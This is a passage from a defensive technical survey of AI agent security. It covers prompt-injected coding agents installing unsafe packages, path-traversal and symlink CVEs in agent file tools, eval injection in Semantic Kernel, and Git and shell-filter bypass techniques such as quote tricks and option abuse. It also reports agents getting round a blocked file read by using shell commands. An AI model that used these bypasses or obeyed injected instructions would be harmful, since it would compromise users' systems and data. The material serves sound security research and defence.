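The framework can also change what a model decides to do. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, asked coding agents to set up software projects whose documentation led to unsafe packages. Some projects named the wrong package, some pointed to an untrusted package server, and some required a version with a known vulnerability. An agent passed only if it avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything, since installation can run the package's code. The researchers tested nine combinations of model and framework, and gave two models identical projects in both Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI:

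| Model | Attack | Caught in Claude Code | Caught in Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Package server on the local machine | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Package server on the public internet | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Build file that redirects installation | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

These differences are too large to be chance, and they run in both directions, so neither framework is safer with every model. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that Claude Code's pause before each command gave Opus time to act on its suspicions, and that Copilot CLI's security instructions made Sonnet wary of unfamiliar internet addresses. Both explanations are plausible, but the frameworks differ in many ways and the experiment did not test each feature separately. The differences are all in whether an agent attempted the install. Once it issued the command, neither framework verified the package's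 source.

One attack succeeded against all nine combinations. When a project required a package version with a known vulnerability, none of them declined to install it in any of 30 trials. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to check versions against known vulnerabilities, it caught one such package in 10 of 10 trials, compared with 2 of 10 in a fresh set of trials without the instruction. An attack can therefore succeed against every model in a test even when a change to the prompt would help at least one of them catch it.

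### What small samples can support

*Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (Nguyen and Husain, 2025) used a proper crossed design, running 13 attacks on each of five models in both AutoGen and CrewAI, for a total of 130 cases. The 26 cases per model are too few to rank the models. Nova Pro refused the most, 12, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 refused the fewest, 10 each. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

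Nova Pro, at the top of this ranking, refused only two more of its 26 cases than the two models in last place. If each model's cases were independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate would be about 29% to 65% for Nova Pro and 22% to 57% for the last two. These intervals overlap so much that the order could easily reverse in a second run. In Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, Nova Pro was the most vulnerable of 18 models. The two experiments used different kinds of attack, so their results do not contradict each other, but a buyer who relied on the earlier ranking could have chosen badly.

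The difference between the frameworks has more support, with 34 refusals out of 65 in AutoGen and 20 out of 65 in CrewAI. But it rests on only 13 attacks, and it varied widely between models. Grok 2 refused eight attacks in AutoGen, tied for the most of any model, and two in CrewAI, the fewest of any model. Nguyen and Husain suggest that AutoGen's explicit handovers between agents give a model more chances to refuse, but their data are not enough to confirm this.

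Their scoring has two problems that a larger sample would not correct. It counts an attack as successful even when an outside safeguard blocked the agent's action, so a working sandbox would not have improved the score. One of the 13 attacks was also a request for legitimate student data, intended as a baseline, and complying with it counted as a success for the attacker.

### Repeated exposure

A low success rate for one exposure can still mean a high risk over time. If each exposure succeeds with probability *p* and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* exposures is

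1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At Claude Fable 5's rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one successful attack in 500 exposures is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or about 87%. An exposure is an encounter with an attack, so ordinary documents do not count. A company with 100 agents would reach 500 exposures if each agent encountered five attacks. The chance passes one half at 173 exposures. Halving the rate to 0.2% would lower the chance for 500 exposures only to about 63%.

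The rate is uncertain because it comes from two successes in 465 trials. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.12% to 1.6%, so the chance of at least one success in 500 exposures ranges from about 45% to more than 99%.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their experiment twice, and 93.5% of the combinations of attack, model and framework had the same result both times. If each trial had succeeded independently with a probability of 22.9%, the overall success rate, the two runs would have agreed only about 65% of the time. Success therefore depends much more on the combination than on chance.

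Suppose, as an extreme case, that each attack either always works on a given agent or never does, and that 0.4% of attacks work. If one attack is chosen at random and tried on the agent 500 times, the chance of harm is still 0.4%, because every attempt has the same result. The 87% figure applies to 500 different attacks whose results are independent. An attacker who can test attacks on their own copy of the agent has a higher chance of success than either figure, since they can send one that they have seen work.

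A tester can avoid the assumption by measuring repeated attempts directly. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) does this with Success@N, the share of test cases in which at least one of *N* separate attempts succeeds. Pirch and colleagues' rule of one success in three trials is similar. These figures are higher than single-attempt success rates, so comparisons between studies have to account for the number of attempts.

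### Whether to invest first in the model or in structure

In *Trojan Horse*, Yang and colleagues advise developers to choose a model for its safety before choosing an agent for its tools, and advise vendors not to rely on framework guardrails alone. Shaikh and Montaruli also recommend treating the choice of model as a security decision. There is a good practical case for this, because changing the model may require only a new setting. In their experiment, doing so could reduce successful attacks from about half of trials to fewer than one in 200. No framework they tested offered a comparable improvement.

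Users also cannot count on framework developers to add the missing checks. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five vulnerability reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library was not the right place to validate tool descriptions, and Microsoft replied that AutoGen's documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted. Whoever deploys the agent therefore has to add the checks or choose a model that is less vulnerable without them.

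But a model's measured resistance may not last. Eight of the 18 model names in the experiment did not specify a dated version, so a provider could replace the model behind the name without the user noticing. The attacks also came from published techniques, and some models may have been trained on similar ones. The direct attacks in *Trojan Horse* suggest how much resistance an adaptive attacker can remove.

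Structural controls can catch actions the model overlooks. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a program of about 400 lines that inspects each install command before it runs and checks package names, sources and versions. It caught ten of eleven scenarios, including the vulnerable versions that every agent had installed. It missed an error message recommending an unrelated package, which every agent had refused to install. They tested the program on the scenarios they had designed it for. It also checks only one way of installing packages, so an agent that used another would bypass it.

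The studies that favour better models mostly measured whether agents attempt an attack, while those that favour structural controls mostly measured whether the attempt takes effect. Neither group compared a better model with a strong structural control on the same attacks, so their percentages don't show which to invest in first. The repeated-exposure calculation is a better basis for choosing. Where a developer can state the forbidden action as a rule, such as sending data to an unlisted host, structural controls should come first, because a correct rule keeps the chance of harm at zero however many attacks arrive. A more resistant model helps most with actions the agent must be free to take, such as writing the figures in a sales report. Someone who cannot change the software this week should switch to a more resistant model in the meantime.

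### When "regardless of model" is accurate

The phrase is accurate when the harm follows from a call that any model could make and that nothing outside the model would stop. The test is to send the call from a script, with the agent's permissions, and see whether the harm occurs. Unit 42's transaction tool fits this description, as do the 40 web vulnerabilities that a script could exploit through the reference interface in *The Agent in the Middle*. LangGraph's injection flaw fits it more clearly, because the attack did not have to mislead a model. The six attacks that worked on IronClaw with all four models probably fit too, although Pirch and colleagues did not run them from a script.

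As complete attacks, poisoned tool descriptions, disguised code and untrusted package servers do not work equally well across models, because some models resisted them far better than others. Each may still end in a structural flaw. In Shaikh and Montaruli's set-up, the tool for sending web requests accepted the attacker's address from any model that supplied it. The missing limit on addresses is exploitable regardless of model, but the chance that an agent will exploit it depends on the model, the framework and the wording of the attack.

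## Limiting which files an agent can read and write

Restricting an agent to reading and writing files inside its workspace is among the easiest structural controls to state. Enforcing it takes more care because the framework receives a path, which is only a name for a file. Path traversal exploits faulty checks that examine the name without determining which file the operating system will open.

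A faulty check will accept the next dangerous path it receives, however well the model behaves. The model may also notice the problem too late. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's account of flaws in an MCP file server, describes a test in which Claude opened a directory outside the permitted ones. Claude then checked the list of permitted directories and remarked that this might be a security vulnerability, but the server had already given it access.

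Many cases of agents misusing files involve no attacker. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The model took a wrong action in 130 of them and followed injected instructions in only 21. One agent, asked to find a file in the project, searched the user's entire home directory.

### Validating a path

Path validation means working out which file a path really leads to and allowing access only if the rules permit that file. The steps below largely follow the design in *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026), which presents ZTAC, an experimental system for confining coding agents.

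1. Join the requested path to the workspace's root directory, and refuse absolute paths. Python's standard join function silently discards the root if the request is absolute.
2. Resolve the result as the kernel would, following each symbolic link and each step to a parent directory in order. For a file that does not exist yet, resolve the part of the path that does exist, append the rest, and refuse any parent step in the rest.
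3. Compare the result with the workspace's own resolved path, one component at a time. A component is the text between two slashes.
4. Apply any rules about particular files, such as a ban on reading `.env`, to the resolved path, and ignore letter case.
5. Ask the kernel how many names the file has. If it has more than one, refuse or ask a person.
6. Open the file by starting from a handle on the workspace directory and descending one component at a time, with an instruction to the kernel not to follow links. Then confirm that the opened file has the device and inode numbers recorded during the check. Together these numbers identify a file whatever its name.

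In step 2, many programs delete parent steps (`..`) from the path text before looking at the disk. This can give the wrong answer, because the kernel follows links first, so a parent step after a link leads to the parent of the link's target. The check has to follow links in the same order.

Links that point to a location inside the workspace still work, because step 2 replaces each one with its target. The path in step 6 therefore contains no links, so if the kernel encounters one there, someone added it after the check.

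Suppose the sales agent runs on a Mac with the workspace `/Users/ana/sales`, where a file called `.env` holds the database password and a rule forbids reading it. A simple check might remove parent steps from the text, test whether the result begins with `/Users/ana/sales`, and compare the file name with `.env` exactly. Here is how it would handle five requests, and which of the steps above gives the right answer:

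| Request | File it leads to | Simple check | Full validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reports/march.md` | `/Users/ana/sales/reports/march.md` | Allows | Allows |
| `../taxes/2025.csv` | `/Users/ana/taxes/2025.csv` | Refuses | Step 3 refuses |
| `../sales-payroll/staff.csv` | `/Users/ana/sales-payroll/staff.csv` | Allows | Step 3 refuses, since `sales-payroll` is not `sales` |
| `latest.csv`, a symbolic link | `/Users/ana/taxes/2025.csv` | Allows | Step 2 finds the target and step 3 refuses |
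| `.ENV` | `/Users/ana/sales/.env` | Allows | Step 4 refuses |

The simple check catches the parent-directory request, the textbook form of path traversal, but misses the other three requests. A tester who tries only paths containing `..` would conclude that the check works.

The last request succeeds against the simple check because macOS ignores letter case by default. A case mismatch does little harm at the workspace boundary, where it causes a refusal, but it can let a request past a rule meant to forbid it. Commey found this mistake in ZTAC's code. The operating system returned the stored spelling of an existing file's path, but the path of a new file kept the spelling in the request. A request to create a new file in a protected directory therefore matched no rule if it spelled the directory's name in capitals.

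Step 5 deals with hard links, which are additional directory entries for the same file. All of a file's entries are equivalent, so resolving a hard link returns the requested name. If that name is inside the workspace, the request passes the first four steps even when the file's other name is outside. The kernel counts a file's names but provides no easy way to list them. Git does not store hard links, so a downloaded repository cannot contain one, but a program that the agent runs can create one. Refusing every file with more than one name causes false alarms, because Git creates harmless hard links when it copies a repository from elsewhere on the same disk.

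### A file tool without a check

The flaw that allowed unintended file writes in Semantic Kernel, the older Microsoft toolkit, arose because nothing checked the file path. One of the toolkit's plugins runs Python code from the model in a cloud sandbox, which cannot access files on the host, the machine running the agent. Two helper functions on the host copy files into and out of the sandbox.

According to Microsoft, the download helper in the .NET version accidentally had a `KernelFunction` marker, which makes a function available to the model as a tool. The model could therefore call the helper and set `localFilePath`, the argument that decides where on the host the file goes. An attacker who had hijacked the model could write content of their choice wherever the agent's account could write, which is usually enough to run code on the host. The attacker didn't have to break the sandbox,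 because the helper ran outside it and copied the file from the sandbox to the host.

The upload helper in both the .NET and Python versions accepted any path on the host, so a hijacked agent could copy a private key into the sandbox.

MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) records the download flaw as CVE-2026-25592 and gives it the maximum severity score of 10.0. It classifies the flaw as path traversal, although exploiting it did not require a path crafted to get past a check.

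In version 1.71.0, Microsoft removed the marker, so that only the developer's own code can call the download helper. For those calls, it also added validation that converts the path to its full form with `Path.GetFullPath` and compares it with an allowlist of directories. Microsoft added similar protection for uploads, but developers have to turn it on. Anyone who can't upgrade can use a filter, suggested in MITRE's record, that inspects each call to either helper and permits only listed paths.

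Removing the model's access to the function is the stronger fix because it leaves no check to get wrong. This was possible here because the model didn't need to choose paths on the host. Path validation matters when an application's own code passes the function a path that the model has influenced. `Path.GetFullPath` resolves `..` segments but does not follow symbolic links, so developers should allowlist only directories where an attacker cannot create a link.

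An inventory of the agent's tools would also have revealed the flaw, because the framework advertised the download helper to the model.

### Checks that compared the wrong thing

Two Anthropic products did check paths, but both made the mistake in the third row of the table. Anthropic's reference MCP server for files lets a user list the directories an agent may access. Beber found that the server tested whether the requested path began with the text of a permitted directory (CVE-2025-53110). Claude Code had the same weakness in the check meant to keep it inside its working directory. MITRE's *Claude Code Research Preview has a Path Restriction Bypass* (2025) describes the flaw as matching prefixes instead of comparing resolved paths (CVE-2025-54794).

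This mistake exposes only directories whose names begin with the permitted directory's name. For Claude Code, the record lists two conditions for an attack. Such a directory must exist or the attacker must be able to create it, and the attacker must get text into the model's context. People often meet the first condition by keeping a `project-old` or `project-backup` next to `project`. The record scores the flaw 7.7, on a newer version of the scale than the one used for Semantic Kernel's 10.0.

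The MCP server's second flaw (CVE-2025-53109) had wider consequences. The server followed symbolic links and raised an error when a target lay outside the permitted directories, but an error handler written for files that do not exist yet caught this error too. The handler then checked only the directory that contained the link. If that directory was permitted, the handler returned the original path for the server to open. A link in a permitted directory could therefore give access to any file that the server's account could reach.

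Comparing whole path components fixes the first flaw. Fixing the second requires code that distinguishes a missing file from a forbidden one and denies access on any error it does not recognise. Both are ordinary programming mistakes, and a reviewer can look for them in any framework by searching for prefix tests on paths and for error handlers around the path check.

Beber reported the two server flaws on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released a patch on 1 July. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01 as the first patched versions. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 0.2.111, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) notes that users with automatic updates received the fix. Anyone who has pinned the server's version in a configuration file would have to change it by hand.

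### When the file changes after the check

Even a correct path check is valid only at the moment it runs. In a check-to-use race, someone changes what a path leads to after the framework approves it but before the framework opens the file. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) gives the usual example. A program resolves all the links in a path, confirms that the result is inside the permitted directory, and then opens it by name. If an attacker has replaced one of the directories with a symbolic link in the meantime, the kernel follows the link.

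Such races used to need an attacker with access to the machine. An agent makes them easier, because a hijacked model can use the framework to start a background program that modifies directories while the framework handles later requests.

Commey discovered this flaw in an earlier version of ZTAC. ZTAC opens files through a broker, a separate program that checks each of the agent's requests. The broker resolved and checked the path correctly, then opened it by name and told the kernel not to follow a link in the last component. A directory in the middle of the path had no such protection. The repaired system has two defences. One is the descent through the path in step 6 above, which refuses a link at any level. The other forbids programs that the agent starts from creating further processes, so none of them can remain running when the next request arrives. Commey then tried to swap a directory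 for a link, ten times with each combination of the two:

| Component-by-component opening | Ban on new processes | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 10 of 10 |
| On | Off | 0 of 10 |
| Off | On | 0 of 10 |
| On | On | 0 of 10 |

Zero successes in ten trials does not by itself rule out a success rate of up to about 30%. The better reason to trust the result is that neither defence depends on timing. The first makes the kernel refuse the link whenever it appears, and the second leaves no program to make the swap. Removing either defence alone changed nothing in this test, so an evaluator who removes only one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither is needed.

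Opening paths one component at a time suits more agents than banning new processes. Compilers and test runners routinely start other programs, so a ban stops ordinary development work.

Writing is harder to protect than reading. ZTAC writes new content to a temporary file and then renames it over the target, which replaces a symbolic link at the destination instead of following it. But it checks the target and renames the file in separate system calls. The gap between the two calls is safe only because the broker handles one request at a time and no program from the agent runs between requests. Commey acknowledges that these conditions do not rule out interference from outside programs, such as the developer's own editor.

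### File interfaces that enforce the boundary

Most developers should not write steps 2, 3 and 6 themselves, because operating systems and programming languages now offer functions that combine them. The caller supplies an open directory and a path, and the function either opens a file beneath that directory or fails.

The Linux system call `openat2` has done this since kernel 5.6. Its flags, described in the Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, control how the kernel resolves the path. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes the call fail if any component leads outside the directory. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` treats the directory as the top of the file system, so even an absolute link resolves inside it. `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` rejects links anywhere in the path. The older `O_NOFOLLOW` checks only the last component, and Commey's test exploited that gap. The kernel resolves the path and opens the file in one call, and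 it returns an error if directories move and it cannot confirm that a `..` step stayed inside. FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent to `RESOLVE_BENEATH`.

The Go programming language added a similar type, `os.Root`, in version 1.24. It follows symbolic links that stay inside the directory and rejects those that lead outside it. Neil suggests considering it wherever code joins a fixed directory to a file name from outside the program, as an agent's file tool does. The Rust library cap-std offers a directory type with the same purpose on Linux, macOS, FreeBSD and Windows.

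These interfaces have also had flaws. In July 2026, Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) disclosed that `os.Root` followed a link out of the directory if the path ended in a slash. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-39822* traces this to `O_NOFOLLOW`, which does not stop the kernel from following a link with a slash after it. Handwritten code that opens a path one component at a time should therefore strip trailing slashes. Go fixed the flaw in versions 1.25.12 and 1.26.5. An earlier flaw, recorded by Go (2026) in March, was a race in listing a directory that leaked only information about outside files, such as their size.

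On Windows, cap-std blocked reserved names such as `COM1`, which refer to devices rather than files, but according to CIRCL's *GHSA-hxf5-99xg-86hw* it did not block the same names written with superscript digits. Its maintainers have fixed this as well. A team that relies on one of these interfaces still has to install updates, but one update fixes every file tool that uses the interface, while hand-written checks have to be fixed separately.

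All three interfaces still open hard links, because a hard link is an ordinary directory entry. According to Go's documentation, `os.Root` also does not block device files or bind mounts, which make one directory appear inside another. Creating a bind mount normally requires administrator rights, so an attacker with only the agent's permissions should not be able to add one. The interfaces enforce only the outer boundary, so a rule about a file inside it, such as `.env`, needs its own check.

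The language a tool is written in can limit its defenses. Neil notes that the file functions in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, lack the `openat` family of calls, so even Go's `os.Root` is open to races when Go code runs on top of them. The MCP filesystem server and many other agent tools are Node.js programs. Their developers can resolve links and compare path components correctly, but to close the race they need a helper program in another language or a restriction from the operating system.

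### Code that opens files itself

Path validation applies only to files that the framework opens for the model, so shell commands and scripts bypass it. In the sales agent's inventory, `run_analysis` could bypass it this way. Zhong and colleagues found this gap in 77 of their 290 reports. In several, the framework blocked its built-in tool from reading a file, and the agent then printed the same file with the shell command `cat`.

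Safe file interfaces don't contain untrusted code, because they protect only code that uses them. According to its documentation, the cap-std library "is not a sandbox for untrusted Rust code", since such code can call the ordinary file functions instead.

One response is to enforce the rules in the file system, which every process has to use to reach files. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits on top of the existing one. The agent's commands can access the disk only through YoloFS, so the same rules apply to a built-in tool, a shell command and a script hidden inside a software package.

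YoloFS treats changes and reads differently because a user can undo a change but not a read. It keeps every change in a staging area and leaves the real files untouched until the user reviews and accepts the changes. After each command, the agent sees a list of the files the command created, altered or deleted, and can return to an earlier snapshot. For reads, the user attaches rules to paths, and each path inherits the rule of its nearest parent directory. If a rule requires the user's approval, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user which file it is trying to open. The agent cannot change the rules, approve its own requests or accept its own changes.

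The researchers tested YoloFS on eleven tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, for example, a code-checking tool deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code allowed the damage in ten tasks and consulted the user in one. With it, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task. For example, it assumed that a deployment script was meant to delete the source code after copying it. With YoloFS, the real files were still intact in all eleven tasks because nobody had accepted the changes.

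On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced interruptions to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. OpenAI's Codex, with its own sandbox, completed every task and also averaged 0.4 interruptions. Since the two interrupted users about equally often, the case for YoloFS over Codex depends on recovery and on clearer questions to the user.

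These experiments tested accidents more than attacks, and a hijacked agent has no reason to undo what its attacker wanted. Staging would still keep a hijacked agent's changes away from the real files, but the user would have to recognise them during the review. The eleven projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code each, which made damage easy to notice. The rules on reading had no comparable test, since the simulated user in the 112 tasks approved every request. YoloFS handles only files, so it cannot take back data that a program has sent over the network.

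### Sensitive files inside the workspace

A boundary around the workspace does not distinguish between the files inside it. Among the incidents and demonstrated exploits that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 42% involved harm outside the project directory. Even a perfect boundary would not have prevented the other 58%, which included cases such as agents overwriting source files with placeholder text or discarding work that nobody had saved elsewhere. These shares are uncertain because the researchers relied on public reports, and people may be more likely to report dramatic losses.

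Passwords and access keys are a particular problem because developers often keep them in project files such as `.env`. The safest remedy is to store them outside the workspace. Where this is impractical, a rule can forbid the agent to read files with certain names. The rule must withstand the same tricks as the outer boundary. Commey lists three aliases for `.env`: a symbolic link named `config.txt`, a hard link named `CHANGELOG.txt`, and the capitalised `.ENV`. In an incident known as GhostApproval, six coding assistants wrote through a symbolic link to a file in the user's home directory. A rule about names also protects only the files it lists, so it would miss a password in `notes.txt`.

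The agent needs other sensitive files for its work. The sales agent, for example, cannot summarise a customer list without reading it. Once it has read the list, a hijacked model can copy it into any file it is allowed to write or any web request it is allowed to send. Path validation does not prevent this, because the file's location is permitted.

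## Handling generated code and shell commands

Path validation does not help with shell commands and scripts, whose effects are much harder to work out in advance. The right control depends on why the framework runs the text at all:

| Situation | Example in the sales agent | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A framework evaluates data as code by mistake | A region name ends up inside a Python expression | Stop evaluating it |
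| A fixed program runs with arguments the model chose | A search program looks for a phrase in old reports | Build the argument list in code and limit what the model can fill in |
| The agent writes code and runs it | `run_analysis` runs a Python script | Confine the process through the operating system |

### Data that a framework evaluates as code

Semantic Kernel, the Microsoft toolkit whose download helper let a hijacked model write files on the host, had a second critical flaw, CVE-2026-26030. It affected Python agents that used the toolkit's search plugin with its in-memory store and default filter. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated it on an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model passed the city to the search tool. To filter out hotels elsewhere, the plugin put the city's name between quotation marks in a line of Python and passed the line to `eval`.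 A value that contained a quotation mark could end the name early, and Python would run what followed as code.

The developers had added three defenses against this danger. Before running the line, a validator parsed it and accepted only a lambda expression, which is a small unnamed function. The validator also rejected names on a blocklist, such as `eval` and `open`. The plugin then ran the expression with Python's built-in functions removed. The researchers bypassed all three defenses with a valid lambda expression that used only names missing from the blocklist. Removing the built-in functions didn't stop them because Python links every value to its type and types to one another, and code can follow these links from an ordinary value to a function that starts programs.

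Version 1.39.4 mostly replaces the blocklist with allowlists. A filter may now contain only comparisons, arithmetic, simple logic and literal values. It may call only listed functions and name only one variable, the record it is testing. These limits make the filter language small enough for a reviewer to consider everything it can express. A blocklist of dangerous attributes remains as an extra layer.

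A simpler design would avoid `eval`. Selecting hotels in one city takes a field, an operator and a value. Ordinary code can compare the field with the value while treating the value as data rather than program text, as a parameterised database query does. Richer filters can work the same way if the model fills in a list of conditions and the framework accepts only known fields and operators.

Upgrading fixes the flaw but doesn't show whether anyone exploited it earlier. Microsoft recommends looking for unexpected programs or network connections that the agent's process started at any time while the vulnerable version was running.

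### Why a command's name does not fix its effect

Many agents search files or inspect a project's history by running programs such as `grep` or Git. To avoid constantly interrupting the user, developers allowlist commands that seem to only read data, and the framework runs those without asking. But a program's options can make it write files or start other programs.

OpenAI's Codex had a flaw of this kind. It ran allowlisted commands outside the sandbox and without approval, and its allowlist accepted five Git subcommands without checking anything after the subcommand's name. One of them, `show`, displays a saved change and has options that set the wording of its output and send that output to a file. As Fogel (2026) explains in *GitPwned*, a hijacked model could therefore write text of its choice to any file the user could change, including a configuration file that makes Git start a program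 later.

Fogel reported the flaw on 7 January 2026, and OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 on 4 February. According to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, Codex now inspects Git's arguments and configuration overrides, and asks for approval unless the command is read-only. The entry lists several other Git options that could write files or start programs, so blocking the one in Fogel's demonstration would not have been enough.

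The staff who first assessed the report could not reproduce the attack because the model refused the injected instruction. They could have checked immediately by sending the command from a script. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), published the previous October by the security company Trail of Bits, had already described the same use of `git show` against an unnamed agent.

Google's Antigravity, a programming environment built around an agent, had a related flaw in its file-search tool. The tool passed the model's search pattern to the command-line program `fd`. Such programs usually treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, and `fd` has an option that runs another program on the files it finds. A pattern written as that option could therefore make a file search execute code.

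In *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, danusminimus reports that the attack worked even in Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest setting. Secure Mode restricted shell commands, but Antigravity classed the search used in the attack as a built-in tool and ran it before those restrictions applied. Google marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February 2026. Reviewers should look for built-in tools that start programs internally and check that the policy for shell commands also covers them.

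Running commands without a shell does not prevent these attacks. Trail of Bits found that most agents already ran approved commands this way, which stopped attackers from chaining commands together. Its researchers still achieved code execution in three popular agents using only the options of approved commands. One of the three agents filtered out options known to be dangerous, but the filter missed two permitted commands, which the researchers used to write a file and then run it.

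### When a filter and the shell read a command differently

When an agent uses a shell, a filter that checks its commands can miss what will run, because the shell rewrites each command before running it. The shell removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and runs nested commands to insert their output. For example, `da""te` runs the program `date`, but a filter that searches the original text for `date` will not find it. Attackers look for strings that the filter and the shell parse differently.

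Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published by a security company on 30 June 2026, tested eleven open-source agents with five techniques. Three relied on the shell's handling of quotation marks, variables and nested commands. Another hid a command in encoded text, which a decoder then passed to an interpreter. The last involved no disguise and simply used a less obvious program to do the same damage. Adversa AI concluded that ten of the eleven agents left the route from model to shell exploitable, though only five of the ten had a filter that misjudged commands:

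| Design | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter searches the original text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Missed 16 of 16 test commands in opencode, 22 of 23 in Goose, and all five techniques in Hermes |
| Filter splits the command into words first | Cline (optional filter), Roo Code | Missed 2 of 13 in Cline and 4 of 18 in Roo Code |
| No filter by default, so the user approves commands | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No barrier once a setting allows commands to run automatically |
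| Container by default | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Protected the host until someone switched the container off |
| Filter follows more of the shell's rules | Continue | None of 21 test commands ran without permission |

Adversa AI took each filter from the agent's source code and tested it directly, so these counts do not depend on a model. A complete attack also needs a model to issue the command, and Adversa AI ran complete attacks only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model refused a plain request to run a destructive command but issued the same command when a project file presented it as routine work.

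Continue, the eleventh agent, differs in several ways. It splits a command into words as the shell would, which removes the extra quotation marks. It asks the user about any command that contains a variable, whichever program the command names, and any command that feeds text to an interpreter. It also checks nested commands, and treats the outer command at least as strictly as the inner one. It refuses a fixed list of destructive commands even if the user's settings would permit them.

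Adversa AI calls this design sound, which is too strong given the gaps it reports. Continue can miss a command nested inside a quoted argument, and it does not detect every option that makes an ordinary program destructive. Much of its protection also depends on how the user answers its approval prompts. The command-line version has an automatic mode that skips these prompts. In that mode, 18 of 24 attack commands ran or would have run, and Continue refused only the other six. Continue also prompts for harmless commands that mention the user's home directory, which gives people a reason to turn on automatic mode.

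GuardFall did not cover commercial products, but they can have the same weakness. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites CVE-2025-66032, in which altered spacing and abbreviated options got past Claude Code's check for read-only commands. The paper's own checker, also called CARE, undoes common disguises, parses the command, and scores it by program, file paths and known dangerous patterns. It sends only borderline cases to an LLM. On a balanced test set, CARE wrongly flagged 0.91% of harmless commands and reached an F1 score of 85.64%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful commands caught. If half the commands were harmful, these figures imply that CARE missed about a quarter of the harmful ones. The paper describes CARE as an addition to a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

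A denylist, or list of forbidden commands, cannot block commands its author left out, even with better parsing. For *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) collected 1,709 denylists for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode from GitHub. Their system used an LLM to suggest other commands that might have the same effect as the forbidden ones, ran each in a sandbox, and checked its effect on a test file. They examined seven file operations, including reading, writing and deleting. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that tried to block it missed at least one command that performs it. Completing a list would take 217 more commands on average.

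Professional developers have the same difficulty. Chen and Lin found that Claude Code's built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code omitted a standard text-processing utility that can start a shell. Some omissions may be deliberate, because a program with several functions is often too useful to forbid. An allowlist is easier to get right, because forgetting a command causes an inconvenience rather than a breach. In GuardFall, Cline's filter missed 8 of 13 test commands with a denylist alone, but only 2 of them when it also used an allowlist.

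### A safer way to start a program

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, argue that a policy has to consider the exact invocation, including its arguments, directory, configuration and side effects. It is easier to do this if the framework builds the invocation itself and leaves the model only a few values to fill in:

1. Start the program directly, without a shell, and give its full path. The model cannot then substitute another program with the same name.
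2. Pass the arguments as a list. A value that contains spaces or quotation marks remains a single argument.
3. Write a separate tool for each permitted subcommand, and let the model choose only from listed options.
4. Separate options from data. Many programs accept `--` as a marker that no more options follow. If the program does not, refuse values that begin with a hyphen.
5. Fix the working directory, environment variables and configuration. Otherwise a file in the project may change what the program does.

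Suppose the sales agent has a tool that looks for a phrase in old reports using an imaginary program called `textsearch`. An unsafe version might look like this:

```
function search_reports(phrase):
    command = "textsearch " + phrase + " reports"
    if first_word(command) is in ALLOWED_COMMANDS:
        return run_in_shell(command)
```

The check always passes, because the developer wrote the first word. The phrase then goes to the shell, which interprets any special characters in it. Here is a repaired version:

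```
function search_reports(phrase, ignore_case):
    arguments = ["--no-config", "--plain-text"]
    if ignore_case is true:
        add "--ignore-case" to arguments
    add "--", phrase, "/Users/ana/sales/reports" to arguments
    return run_program("/usr/bin/textsearch", arguments,
                       directory = "/Users/ana/sales",
                       environment = FIXED_ENVIRONMENT)
```

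The model now controls only the phrase and one yes-or-no choice. If the phrase contains a semicolon or starts with a hyphen, `textsearch` looks for that text in the reports. A tool that also let the model choose the directory would need to validate the path.

Trail of Bits considers dedicated tools like this much better than a list of approved commands but weaker than a sandbox, partly because every tool needs its own code and review, and partly because some programs are dangerous even with ordinary arguments. A test runner or build tool executes files from the project, so anyone who can edit those files can decide what it does. In one of Adversa AI's attacks, the agent issued only the project's normal test command, but the attacker had changed the build file so that this command deleted the user's cloud credentials before running the tests. Such tools run arbitrary code even when their arguments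 are fixed, so they need the same treatment as an interpreter.

### Why checking cannot make an interpreter safe

The sales agent's `run_analysis` tool accepts any Python program by design. A developer cannot list the permitted programs in advance, the way they could list currency codes, because the user wants analyses that nobody has written yet. Checking the input would therefore require predicting what each new program will do.

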